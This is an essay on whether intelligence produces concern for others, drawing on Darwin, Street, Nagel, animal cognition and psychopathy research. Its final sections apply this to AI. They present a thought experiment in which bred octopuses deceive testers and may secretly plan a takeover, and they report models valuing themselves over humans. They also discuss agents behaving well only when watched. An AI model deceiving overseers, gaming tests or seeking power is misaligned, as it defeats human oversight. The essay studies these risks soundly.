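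Darwin proposed that any animal with well-marked social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He counted affection between parents and young among these instincts.

In his account, social instincts first lead an animal to enjoy the company of its group, sympathise with its members and help them. As its intellect develops, it constantly remembers what it has done. Hunger and anger pass quickly and are hard to recall vividly, while its attachment to its companions is always present. An animal that took food from a companion when it was hungry will therefore regret it once the hunger has passed. Once the animal has language, its companions can also tell it how they expect it to behave, and habit strengthens its obedience.

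Darwin illustrated the central step with the swallow, which may desert her nestlings late in autumn because the urge to migrate is temporarily stronger than the urge to care for them. Darwin thought that if her mind were active enough to keep picturing them dying of cold and hunger, she would feel "an agony of remorse" when she arrived. Her remorse would require the maternal instinct as well as the memory, because a bird without that instinct could picture the dying nestlings just as vividly without feeling any regret.

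Darwin's argument thus assumes social instincts, and he did not claim that intellect produces them. Darwin called a man "essentially a bad man" if he has no sympathy for others and his harmful desires are still strong when he thinks back on them. All that restrains such a man is the fear of punishment and the belief that considering others serves his long-term interests. He can have a normal human intellect, but it gives him only instrumental reasons to treat others well.

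According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin briefly contrasted his theory of where moral feeling comes from with that of the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who appeared to derive ethics from the human intellect through the association of ideas. Darwin thought Mill's work had a serious fault because it ignored inherited mental qualities.

Since Darwin included parental affection, his proposition may apply to many solitary mammals. A much more intelligent bear might develop a conscience about her cubs. She might eventually care about other bears too, since Darwin thought pleasure in company was probably an extension of the affection between parents and young that stay together for a long time. An octopus would have much less basis for such affection, because its mother dies around the time it hatches. Darwin's proposition doesn't cover highly intelligent animals without social instincts.

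### Whether an intelligent bee would kill her brothers

Darwin did not think every social animal would develop the same conscience as ours. If people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he argued, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill rival daughters. Darwin explained these killings by the good of the community, whereas biologists today would usually start from the genetic interests that Hamilton's rule describes.

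Darwin's account appalled Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer on ethics and religion. She believed that the moral law binds all rational beings, so murder is wrong regardless of how the murderer's species evolved. She protested in 1871 that, on Darwin's account, a different evolutionary history would have made murder right. Darwin first answered her through his wife, in the April 1871 letter *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*. He suggested that even among intelligent bees, the principle of acting for the good of the community would "hold sovereign sway".

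This answer misses Cobbe's main objection. She could accept that the bees act for the good of the hive and still believe they should not kill their brothers for it. She never changed her mind, and in *Agnostic morality* (1883) she recalled warning Darwin that his theory, if people generally accepted it, would "sound the knell of the virtue of mankind", and said she was now more convinced of this than ever.

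The philosopher Henry Sidgwick discussed the bees in an 1872 review of a book of Cobbe's essays. He wrote, "A superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution". This is an early form of the reasoning version of the convergence claim, because Sidgwick expected that a bee who thought well enough would outgrow the brutal part of her nature.

Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, reads Sidgwick's remarks as criticism of Darwin's example, while others think Sidgwick was defending Darwin against Cobbe. On the second reading, Sidgwick thought that different circumstances change which actions promote the general happiness, but not the principle that we should promote it.

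Darwin replied in the second edition of his book that, judging by the habits of many of the peoples he called savages, humans had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, by marriages of one woman to several men, and by promiscuity. He therefore doubted that an intelligent bee's solution would be any milder. This reply is weak because Victorian reports about other peoples were often unreliable, and because what some societies have done does not show what a more reflective being would choose.

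A better reply is that a superior bee might find a milder solution without having milder values. Suppose she notices that the hive wastes food by raising drones and then killing them, so she arranges for the queen to lay fewer drone eggs. Fewer of her brothers would die, but she would care about them no more than before, having used her intelligence only to serve the hive more efficiently. To spare them for their own sake, she would need some sympathy for them as individuals. Arabella Buckley, a science writer who knew both Darwin and Cobbe, thought that social insects lacked this sympathy. In 1881 she described ants as much more devoted to their community than to each other.

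Sidgwick might have answered that reason could supply the missing concern, but he could not prove it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he found that it seems rational to pursue our own happiness and also rational to pursue everyone's, and he could not show which should prevail when they conflict. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, describes this as an unresolved problem. Sidgwick's arguments therefore leave open the possibility that a selfish bee could be as rational as a generous one.

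Darwin also gave reason an important but smaller role. As tribes joined into nations, he wrote, "the simplest reason" would show each person that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would stop them from extending it to all nations, and eventually to other animals. On this account, reason can widen existing sympathy but does not create it in a being that has none.

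### Street on evolution and values

Sidgwick thought the origin of our moral beliefs mattered little, and argued in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876) that evolution has "little or no bearing upon ethics". Street argues almost the opposite. She targets realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Realism would naturally explain the reasoning version of the convergence claim, because intelligent beings might discover the same values just as they might discover the same arithmetic.

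Street starts from the influence of natural selection on what people value. An animal that took kinship as a reason to harm its relatives would leave few descendants. People in many cultures value their own survival, favour their own children and think that they should return favours. These attitudes would have helped their ancestors to reproduce, and chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of them. Street thinks that we inherit basic evaluative tendencies shaped by selection, not considered moral judgements, and that these tendencies strongly influenced the judgements we reach when we reflect.

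Street expects that if we had evolved differently, our considered judgements would have differed in loosely corresponding ways. If we had evolved more like lions, a woman might not resent a man who had killed her children. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only as far as it served the community. Street's examples are all social animals, but the argument extends to solitary ones. An intelligent species that had evolved like octopuses might experience an approaching neighbour mainly as a threat, and might conclude after much thought that a good life is one without neighbours.

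Street admits that her evolutionary premises are speculative. If they are roughly right, realists have to explain how natural selection relates to the independent truths about value they believe in, and she finds both possible answers unsatisfactory.

One answer is that selection's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about what is valuable. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to that truth. Realists may respond that we can correct our values by reasoning. But Street points out that we can examine a value only by relying on other values, which selection has also influenced.

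The other answer is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that evolution may have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street prefers a simpler explanation, which does not need to assume any independent truths about value. The judgement that we should help those who help us led our ancestors to return favours, and this benefited them whether or not the judgement was true.

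Her point about reflection is the most damaging to the reasoning version. A solitary being that examined its values would have to judge each one by the others. It could remove every inconsistency and still give no importance to company.

Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. If he is right, Street has dismissed the second answer too quickly. But if selection led our ancestors towards the truth about value, realists need to explain why it led male lions to kill cubs. They could say that only creatures capable of reasoning can track such truths, but then the lions would not be evidence either way.

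Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) explains that evolution also shaped our judgements about what we have reason to believe. If her argument refutes realism about value, it seems to refute realism about those reasons too, and many people find it absurd that what we should believe depends on our attitudes. The reply has some force, but the two cases may differ. An animal that is wrong about where the cliff edge is will probably die, so it is obvious why selection would favour accurate beliefs about cliffs. It is much less obvious why an animal would benefit from accurate beliefs about value.

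In 2012 the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accepted that evolution can explain why we favour ourselves and our families, but argued that it cannot easily explain the judgement that everyone's good matters equally, since acting on it often benefits strangers at our own expense. They concluded that reason explains this judgement better. An alternative is Darwin's account, in which people reached it by extending sympathy that originally evolved to benefit their own group.

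Even if realism were true, the convergence claim would not follow. The true values would also have to include company and cooperation, and beings that recognised those values would have to want what they recognised as good.

### Whether reason alone can lead to concern for others

Singer had developed his view of reason in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He began with people who have to defend their conduct to the rest of their group. "It benefits me" will not persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that others can accept. Once they accept that, within the group, an interest does not count for more just because it is their own, they cannot easily explain why outsiders' interests should count for less. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can carry us further than we meant to go.

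This is a plausible account of how human concern for others has widened. But a solitary being would have nobody to persuade, so it might never take the first step. The reasoning version needs an argument that works for a being on its own. The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered one in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970).

Nagel compared concern for others with concern for our own future. A sensible person who is not hungry now will still buy food for tomorrow, because tomorrow's hunger will be just as real as today's. Other people are just as real as we are. Suppose I am in pain and believe that I have a reason to stop it. I can also think of myself as just one person among many. If I still believe from that point of view that someone should stop this pain, then the fact that it is mine cannot be what makes it matter. Other people's pain therefore gives me a reason to act too. If I deny this,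 I can no longer hold my belief about my own pain when I think of myself as one person among many.

Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a being that can reflect on its desires has to decide whether they give it good reasons to act. When it decides that an aim is worth pursuing because the aim matters to it, it treats its own ability to choose aims as valuable. Since others have the same ability, she concluded, it must value theirs as well.

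These arguments do not assume that the being already likes others. If either is sound, even a highly intelligent octopus able to reflect on its own motives could reason its way to concern for its neighbours.

An egoist can consistently answer both arguments. She can accept that everyone has a reason to relieve *their own* pain, and can value her own choices while expecting others to value theirs. She applies the same rule to everybody, but it gives her no reason to help anyone else. Nagel and Korsgaard both tried to rule this position out, and philosophers still disagree about whether either succeeded. Nagel later accepted that some reasons hold only for the person who has them.

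The arguments also do not establish the full convergence claim, because they concern the interests of others and not the value of their company. A hermit convinced by Nagel could willingly cooperate when others needed help, for example by sending food to starving strangers, and still live alone without coming to value being with them.

Octopuses and bears do not test these arguments directly. Nagel's argument applies only to beings that think of themselves as one among others, and Korsgaard's only to beings that question their own desires. Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives, and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to think that other animals could do this. Street similarly reserves full evaluative judgement for creatures that can use language to question their own judgements. An octopus that solves a difficult puzzle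 has shown that it can work out how to get food, but nobody has shown that it can ask whether it should have the desires it has. If it cannot, its lack of concern for its neighbours is not evidence of what such questioning would lead to.

Intelligent but solitary animals show that flexible problem solving, curiosity and self-control are not enough to produce social values that noticeably affect behaviour, so a defender of the reasoning version has to rely on reflection in particular. A direct test would need a being that can question its own motives but did not inherit social instincts. Humans can question their motives, but they also descend from social apes and grow up in the care of others, so their concern for others may come from reason, instinct or both.

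## Whether the animal cases apply to minds at or above the human level

No solitary species has language, advanced technology or a body of knowledge that grows from one generation to the next. Humans, who have all three, are intensely social. A defender of the convergence claim can therefore accept that octopuses and bears are clever and solitary, but argue that they are below the level of intelligence at which the claim applies.

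This threshold objection leaves humans as the only test case, so it needs a reason to think that human-level intelligence depends on social life. Research on children and apes offers one.

### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what a person was trying to do.

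| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and far better on the social ones. If humans were simply more intelligent than other apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues took the results as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans have special skills for learning from other people and use them early in life to acquire most of their other abilities. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively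 human skills.

The result has some weaknesses. Humans designed and ran the tasks, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species, and that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, such as judging from a noise where a reward was hidden. Their advantage may therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps* mentions a second study in the same issue of *Science*, which found that apes and monkeys read others' intentions well.

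The orangutans' scores fit the objection less well than the children's do. Adult orangutans mostly forage alone, so if solitary life held back social skills, they should have done worse than chimpanzees on the social tasks. But the two species did not clearly differ on those tasks, and the orangutans scored lower on the physical ones.

A comparison of two orangutan species fits the objection better. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested zoo animals and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean orangutans. They argue that a species with more chances to learn from others should also become better at learning alone over many generations. But two species provide only one comparison. The Sumatran orangutans also explored more cautiously and less roughly, which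 could help with a puzzle whatever caused that style.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

A clever person without other people's knowledge can do surprisingly little. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, illustrates this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers learned to gather and grind it. But they apparently skipped steps in the traditional preparation that make it safe to live on. They ate plenty of it, grew weaker and died. Yandruwandha cooks didn't need to understand the chemistry, because earlier generations had settled on a method that worked.

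The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this build-up of knowledge to a ratchet, because each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds its own. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* reports that children can invent the tool use seen in wild apes on their own. It attributes the range and complexity of human tools to imitation and teaching, for which the evidence in great apes is weak. If so, the difference between a chimpanzee's stick and a radio telescope comes more from what people learn from others than from what any one person can invent.

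Tomasello's account also includes motives. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* quotes his description of "shared intentionality", a set of skills and motivations that lead people to pursue goals together and to share experiences in conversation. The motivations give the threshold objection its best support, because if language requires a wish to share experiences, every species that evolves language will have at least one social motive.

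However, the wish to share could have come from something other than intelligence. *Life history impacts on infancy* points out that the present benefits of cooperation cannot explain why our ancestors evolved a stronger appetite for it and those of chimpanzees did not, since natural selection does not look ahead. One possible explanation lies in infancy. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a proposal by Kliesch about how babies spend their first year. A young chimpanzee can soon explore alone, whereas a human baby is mentally alert but can hardly move, so it watches its carers and learns about the world through them. If Kliesch is right, early helplessness does much to make human learning so social, and an intelligent species with independent young might learn quite differently.

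Muthukrishna's model of brain evolution also links accumulated knowledge to group life, because extreme dependence on shared knowledge arose only among animals that learned from each other. The threshold objection therefore seems right about how a species acquires science and technology, but it is less clear that intelligence makes a species social.

### Kershenbaum's aliens

We cannot rerun human evolution to see whether a solitary species could reach the human level, but we can ask what to expect on other planets. According to Quanta Magazine, Kershenbaum expects social life to evolve there too because he regards evolution as a universal law of nature, like gravity. If cooperation solves problems that occur on most planets, it should evolve on many of them.

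His reasoning is strongest for the aliens we are likely to notice. *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* quotes his view that any aliens we encounter will very probably be more advanced than us, because our technology is so young. He also told the University of Cambridge that if creatures on another planet had intelligence, language, culture and a society like ours, it would be "justifiable to call them human", whatever they looked like. Both remarks concern species that already have a society.

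Intelligent species whose messages we could receive could be a biased sample of intelligent life. Suppose 100 planets each have a species that reasons as well as we do, and 60 of these species are social and 40 solitary. If only the social ones build transmitters, every message we receive will come from a social species. The messages would show that building transmitters requires cooperation, but not how many intelligent beings value company.

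Earth may also provide fewer independent cases of intelligence than it appears to. In online discussions of how often intelligence evolves, one writer has argued that mammals and birds should count as one case, because clever competitors push each other to become cleverer. A critic replied that birds mostly compete with other birds, and that mammals compete with many animals that never became intelligent. The reply seems stronger. The first writer thought the octopus was more plausibly an independent case, because it evolved in the sea. The critic answered that cephalopods also interact with marine mammals, and tentatively ranked cephalopods as less intelligent than the cleverest birds and mammals. If the first writer is right about the octopus, the most independent case of intelligence on Earth is also one of the least sociable animals among the intelligent ones.

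### How a mind became intelligent and what its intelligence does

The main reply to the threshold objection is that it concerns how a species reaches human-level intelligence. A species may need to cooperate for thousands of generations before it has libraries and laboratories, but this does not mean that intelligence makes a being value company.

The physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish illustrates the difference between needing a social species and enjoying company. He identified hydrogen as a distinct gas in 1766 and measured the density of the Earth three decades later. He also avoided people so thoroughly that he ordered his dinner by leaving notes for his housekeeper. His work depended on mathematics and instruments that other people had developed, but he could use them without enjoying company. He did regularly attend dinners with fellow scientists, so he was not wholly solitary,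 and one unusual man cannot show what effect intelligence has in general.

This reply does not refute all of the evolutionary version. If every species that evolves human-level abilities must go through a long period of cooperation, it will probably inherit social motives from that period. But those motives would come from its ancestors' way of life, so the argument would not apply to a mind that acquired the same knowledge without such ancestors.

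### Intelligence and psychopathic traits in humans

If intelligence itself creates concern for others, more intelligent people should tend to be less callous. Researchers have tested something close to this by correlating people's intelligence test scores with their levels of psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness.

*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 94 studies with 46,784 participants. It reported correlations between intelligence and each trait. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. A negative correlation here means that people with higher intelligence scores tend to have less of the trait.

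| Trait | Correlation with overall intelligence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy as a whole | −0.07 |
| Interpersonal side (charm, grandiosity, manipulation) | 0.14 |
| Affective side (callousness, lack of remorse) | −0.16 |
| Lifestyle side (impulsiveness, need for stimulation) | −0.05, not statistically significant |
| Antisocial side (such as early behaviour problems) | −0.12, not statistically significant |

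The affective side of psychopathy matters most here because it is closest to a lack of concern for others. Its correlation with intelligence is in the direction the convergence claim predicts, but it is weak. If intelligence and callousness both follow a bell curve, about 45 per cent of people with above-average intelligence would be more callous than average, compared with about 55 per cent of those with below-average intelligence. For psychopathy as a whole, intelligence accounts for only about 0.5 per cent of the variation between people.

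The results also varied widely between studies. About 83 per cent of the variation in the main result was due to something other than chance, and the team could not consistently explain it by comparing different samples and tests. They had not registered their plan in advance, so they had some freedom in how to group and analyse the data.

A second meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found almost the same figure for psychopathy, −0.075, from 152 results covering 34,253 people. The two analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The second analysis also covered Machiavellianism, a manipulative outlook with no firm moral standards, and narcissism. Both had correlations of about 0.02 with intelligence, too small to distinguish from zero. Unlike the analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, it found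 no link between intelligence and the interpersonal side of psychopathy, so the positive figure in the table may not be reliable.

The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was much stronger, at −0.32, when the researcher pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies. Most of these studies had shown a correlation of about −0.1 on their own. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation. If one group has both lower intelligence scores and more psychopathic traits than another, combining them will produce a negative correlation even if the two traits are unrelated within each group. We would need more of the original data to decide between these explanations.

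The pooled scores also allow a rough test of whether social concern appears only above some level of intelligence. If it did, psychopathy should fall sharply beyond that level, and a curve should fit the data better than a straight line. The most flexible curve explained 11.3 per cent of the variation, only slightly more than the straight line's 10.4 per cent. However, the data provide almost no evidence about exceptionally intelligent people. The average IQ in the sample was 93, and if the scores followed a bell curve, only about three of the 966 people would have had an IQ of 130 or more.

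Studies of prisoners could also distort the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy in either direction, because clever, callous people may be better at staying out of prison, while the clever people who end up there may be unusually callous. A low psychopathy score also isn't the same as valuing company, since a manipulative person may enjoy parties more than a kind person who prefers to live alone.

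Together, these studies make a strong effect of intelligence on human callousness unlikely, at least over the ordinary range of intelligence. They do not rule out a weak effect, which some defenders of the convergence claim might accept. Since every participant belonged to a social species and had carers in infancy, the studies also cannot show how intelligence would affect callousness in a mind with neither a social ancestry nor early care.

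### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis applies to minds at or above the human level, since it holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions: a very simple mind cannot have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind that wants to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long if it succeeds. These exceptions do not favour social goals, so they do not support the convergence claim.

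The thesis could also be true even if there are moral truths. Bostrom pointed out that a being might be excellent at planning but lack the further ability needed to recognise moral truths or respond to them. Someone who agrees with Nagel or Korsgaard that full rationality leads to concern for others could say that such a being is not fully rational, but it could still build a factory or win a war.

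Bostrom also warned against judging the range of possible minds from the people we know. In his example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with all the minds that could exist. The warning also applies to psychopathy research, because even the most callous participant had a human brain. It applies less strongly to octopuses, which are much less like us, though they too evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce.

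The orthogonality thesis leaves open how likely each combination of intelligence and goals is. Even if a superintelligent mind without social values is possible, the process that produces intelligent minds could make such minds rare. To predict the goals of an artificial mind, we need to know how people will make it.

### Octopuses in arguments about artificial minds

Writers on AI have used octopuses to think about this question. In one online discussion, a participant doubted the orthogonality thesis and suggested that some values are richer than others, so more intelligent minds tend to be drawn to them. As evidence, the participant said that people with antisocial personality disorder, a pattern of disregard for others' rights, have lower non-verbal intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues' findings do not support the claim about non-verbal intelligence. They found that the disorder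 had a correlation of −0.13 with overall intelligence but only −0.01 with non-verbal intelligence, the latter based on just three studies.

Another participant replied that extremely intelligent octopuses might feel differently from us about letting mothers die to care for their young, because their species evolved that way. The participant saw no reason to expect good motives from an AI apart from its training data. On this view, a kind AI would be kind because it had learned from kind examples, and a more intelligent AI trained on different data could be less kind. This is an argument by analogy with no experiment behind it, but it is right to compare intelligence and training data as explanations. To separate their effects, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other the same.

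In a longer thought experiment, a company breeds octopuses until they are as capable as the best research scientists. At every stage, the company selects those that seem kind, loyal and obedient. Early generations sometimes deceive their keepers, but later ones pass every behavioural test. Eventually five million of them work together over a computer network and speak a language that no human understands. The question is whether they would secretly plan to take power.

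The writer who described this scenario initially put the probability at about 65 per cent, or about 50 per cent without the private language, and believed that a colleague would put the first figure near 90. After a discussion, the writer gave more weight to the good test results and lowered the estimates to about 50 per cent with the private language and 20 per cent without it. These numbers are one person's judgement rather than measurements, but the size of the revision shows how much the estimates depend on whether good behaviour in tests reveals an animal's motives.

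One critic thought the octopuses would probably be loyal, because people have made dogs friendly and can tame foxes within a few generations. The critic inferred that being nice to humans must be easier to breed into an animal than the ability to do research. The fox example gives this some support. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in the Soviet Union in 1959, and within several generations some pups wagged their tails and whined for human attention. However, he did not start with wild animals, since his foxes came from fur-farm stock that people had kept for decades. A second critic objected that dogs are social and have lived with people for about 10,000 years. Someone else replied that cats are much less cooperative than dogs and still do not usually scheme against their owners.

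Tame foxes show that people can change an animal's social behaviour by selecting for it directly, which is an important point against the convergence claim. They also show why the octopus scenario is not hopeless, since a breeder can produce friendly animals from a solitary species, provided that the breeder selects for friendliness and not just the appearance of it.

The scenario uses little of what biologists know about octopuses. One participant complained that, with so many generations a year and an office messaging system, the animals might as well be AIs. Someone replied that imagining octopuses had helped them set aside assumptions about machines and picture an unfamiliar mind. That seems a reasonable use of the scenario, but it doesn't make real octopuses evidence for the probabilities. Their short lives and dangerous neighbours have no clear counterpart in a data centre.

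### What artificial minds share with social animals and what they lack

The most important difference between language models and octopuses is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, while an octopus learns almost nothing from its parents. That writing is full of friendship, promises and parental love, which gives a model plenty of social behaviour to learn from. A model also doesn't need to hunt and won't be eaten by a larger neighbour, so it lacks some of the pressures that probably made octopuses wary of each other.

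But people also write about cruelty and betrayal, and a system can learn to describe affection without having any. Meadow voles can tell one vole from another but show no preference for their mates. Similarly, a model could predict exactly how a loyal friend would behave and use that ability for some other purpose.

AI systems also lack the histories that produced social motives in animals. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) discusses AI agents with general intelligence, meaning systems that can exploit their surroundings creatively on their own behalf, even in unfamiliar situations. He points out that octopuses and bees share much with us, including basic biology and many needs and dangers. Artificial agents would have no animal-like kinship ties, would not age and die as animals do, and could easily copy their minds. Minai therefore expects them to be harder for us to understand than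 any animal.

If he is right, an artificial mind without kin or parents lacks two of the main known sources of concern for others. Having no rivals would remove a source of hostility too, although AI agents might still compete with people or each other for resources. These differences mainly make the octopus a poor basis for predicting how kind or cruel an artificial mind would be.

Another proposal from the online discussions is that if unrelated animal lineages evolved similar forms of benevolence, the common pattern might be fairly simple, and developers could try to reproduce it in AI. The proposal's writer noted that octopuses have a molecule related to oxytocin but seem not to use it for attachment as mammals do, and that birds and mammals, unlike octopuses, usually invest heavily in their young. This proposal fits the animal evidence better than an appeal to intelligence does. It suggests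 that developers who want a caring machine should study parental care rather than expect care to appear as the machine becomes more intelligent.

There is some evidence that the values of language models converge as the models grow, though not on kindness. Minai cites work by Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that larger models develop more coherent systems of values. In some cases the models valued themselves above humans, which Minai attributes to hidden biases in the training data. He adds that the result depends on the questions researchers ask, which can miss values nobody thought to look for. The finding is therefore limited evidence about these systems' values, but it suggests that values can become more consistent with scale without becoming more social.

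### Whether to presume social values in an AI successor

An AI successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that takes over from humans in shaping the future. Some people presume that a sufficiently intelligent successor would have good values. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues that it would, because complex adaptive systems tend to cooperate. The forum participant who believed in richer values had a similar hope. On this view, those who fear a selfish or solitary successor should explain why it would be an exception.

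The animal evidence gives little reason to place the burden there. Pumas tolerate neighbours at a carcass, and day octopuses hunt with fish, but both get food by cooperating. A system can tend to cooperate because it benefits from it, and stop when it no longer does. A successor much more powerful than its partners could reach that point early.

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the presumption. He thought it an important moral question which kinds of AI would be good successors, and he did not assume that they must share human values. But he rejected the feeling that we should be happy for our artificial descendants whatever they choose to do. He argued that people tend to compare AI to the children they raise, when it would be just as accurate to compare it to the companies they create. Children inherit human motives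 from their parents, while a company can pursue profit even if it employs thousands of sociable people.

Those who still presume good values can point to the training data, which make a language model resemble a child more than a company does. This is their best argument, but it relies on upbringing rather than convergence. If a successor's kindness comes from what it learned, different choices by its developers could produce a successor with different values.

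Minai therefore wants developers to teach values in stages from the beginning, as people do with children, so that the values become part of how the agent thinks. He criticises the common method of training a model on a huge amount of data and correcting its behaviour afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Even then, he says, agents might lose their values under stress or as they learn, and he thinks the most we can expect is behaviour that nearly everyone finds acceptable nearly all the time.

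Even an agent that meets that standard may be behaving acceptably for instrumental reasons. It would be better to test what the agent does when helping brings no reward, nobody can punish it, and it has no reason to think anyone is watching. The last condition may be very hard to arrange for a mind that is good at recognising tests, and will get harder as the mind improves. Minai thinks that if AI agents become much more intelligent than humans, we may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. If so, people would have to find out what a successor values before they depended on those values.
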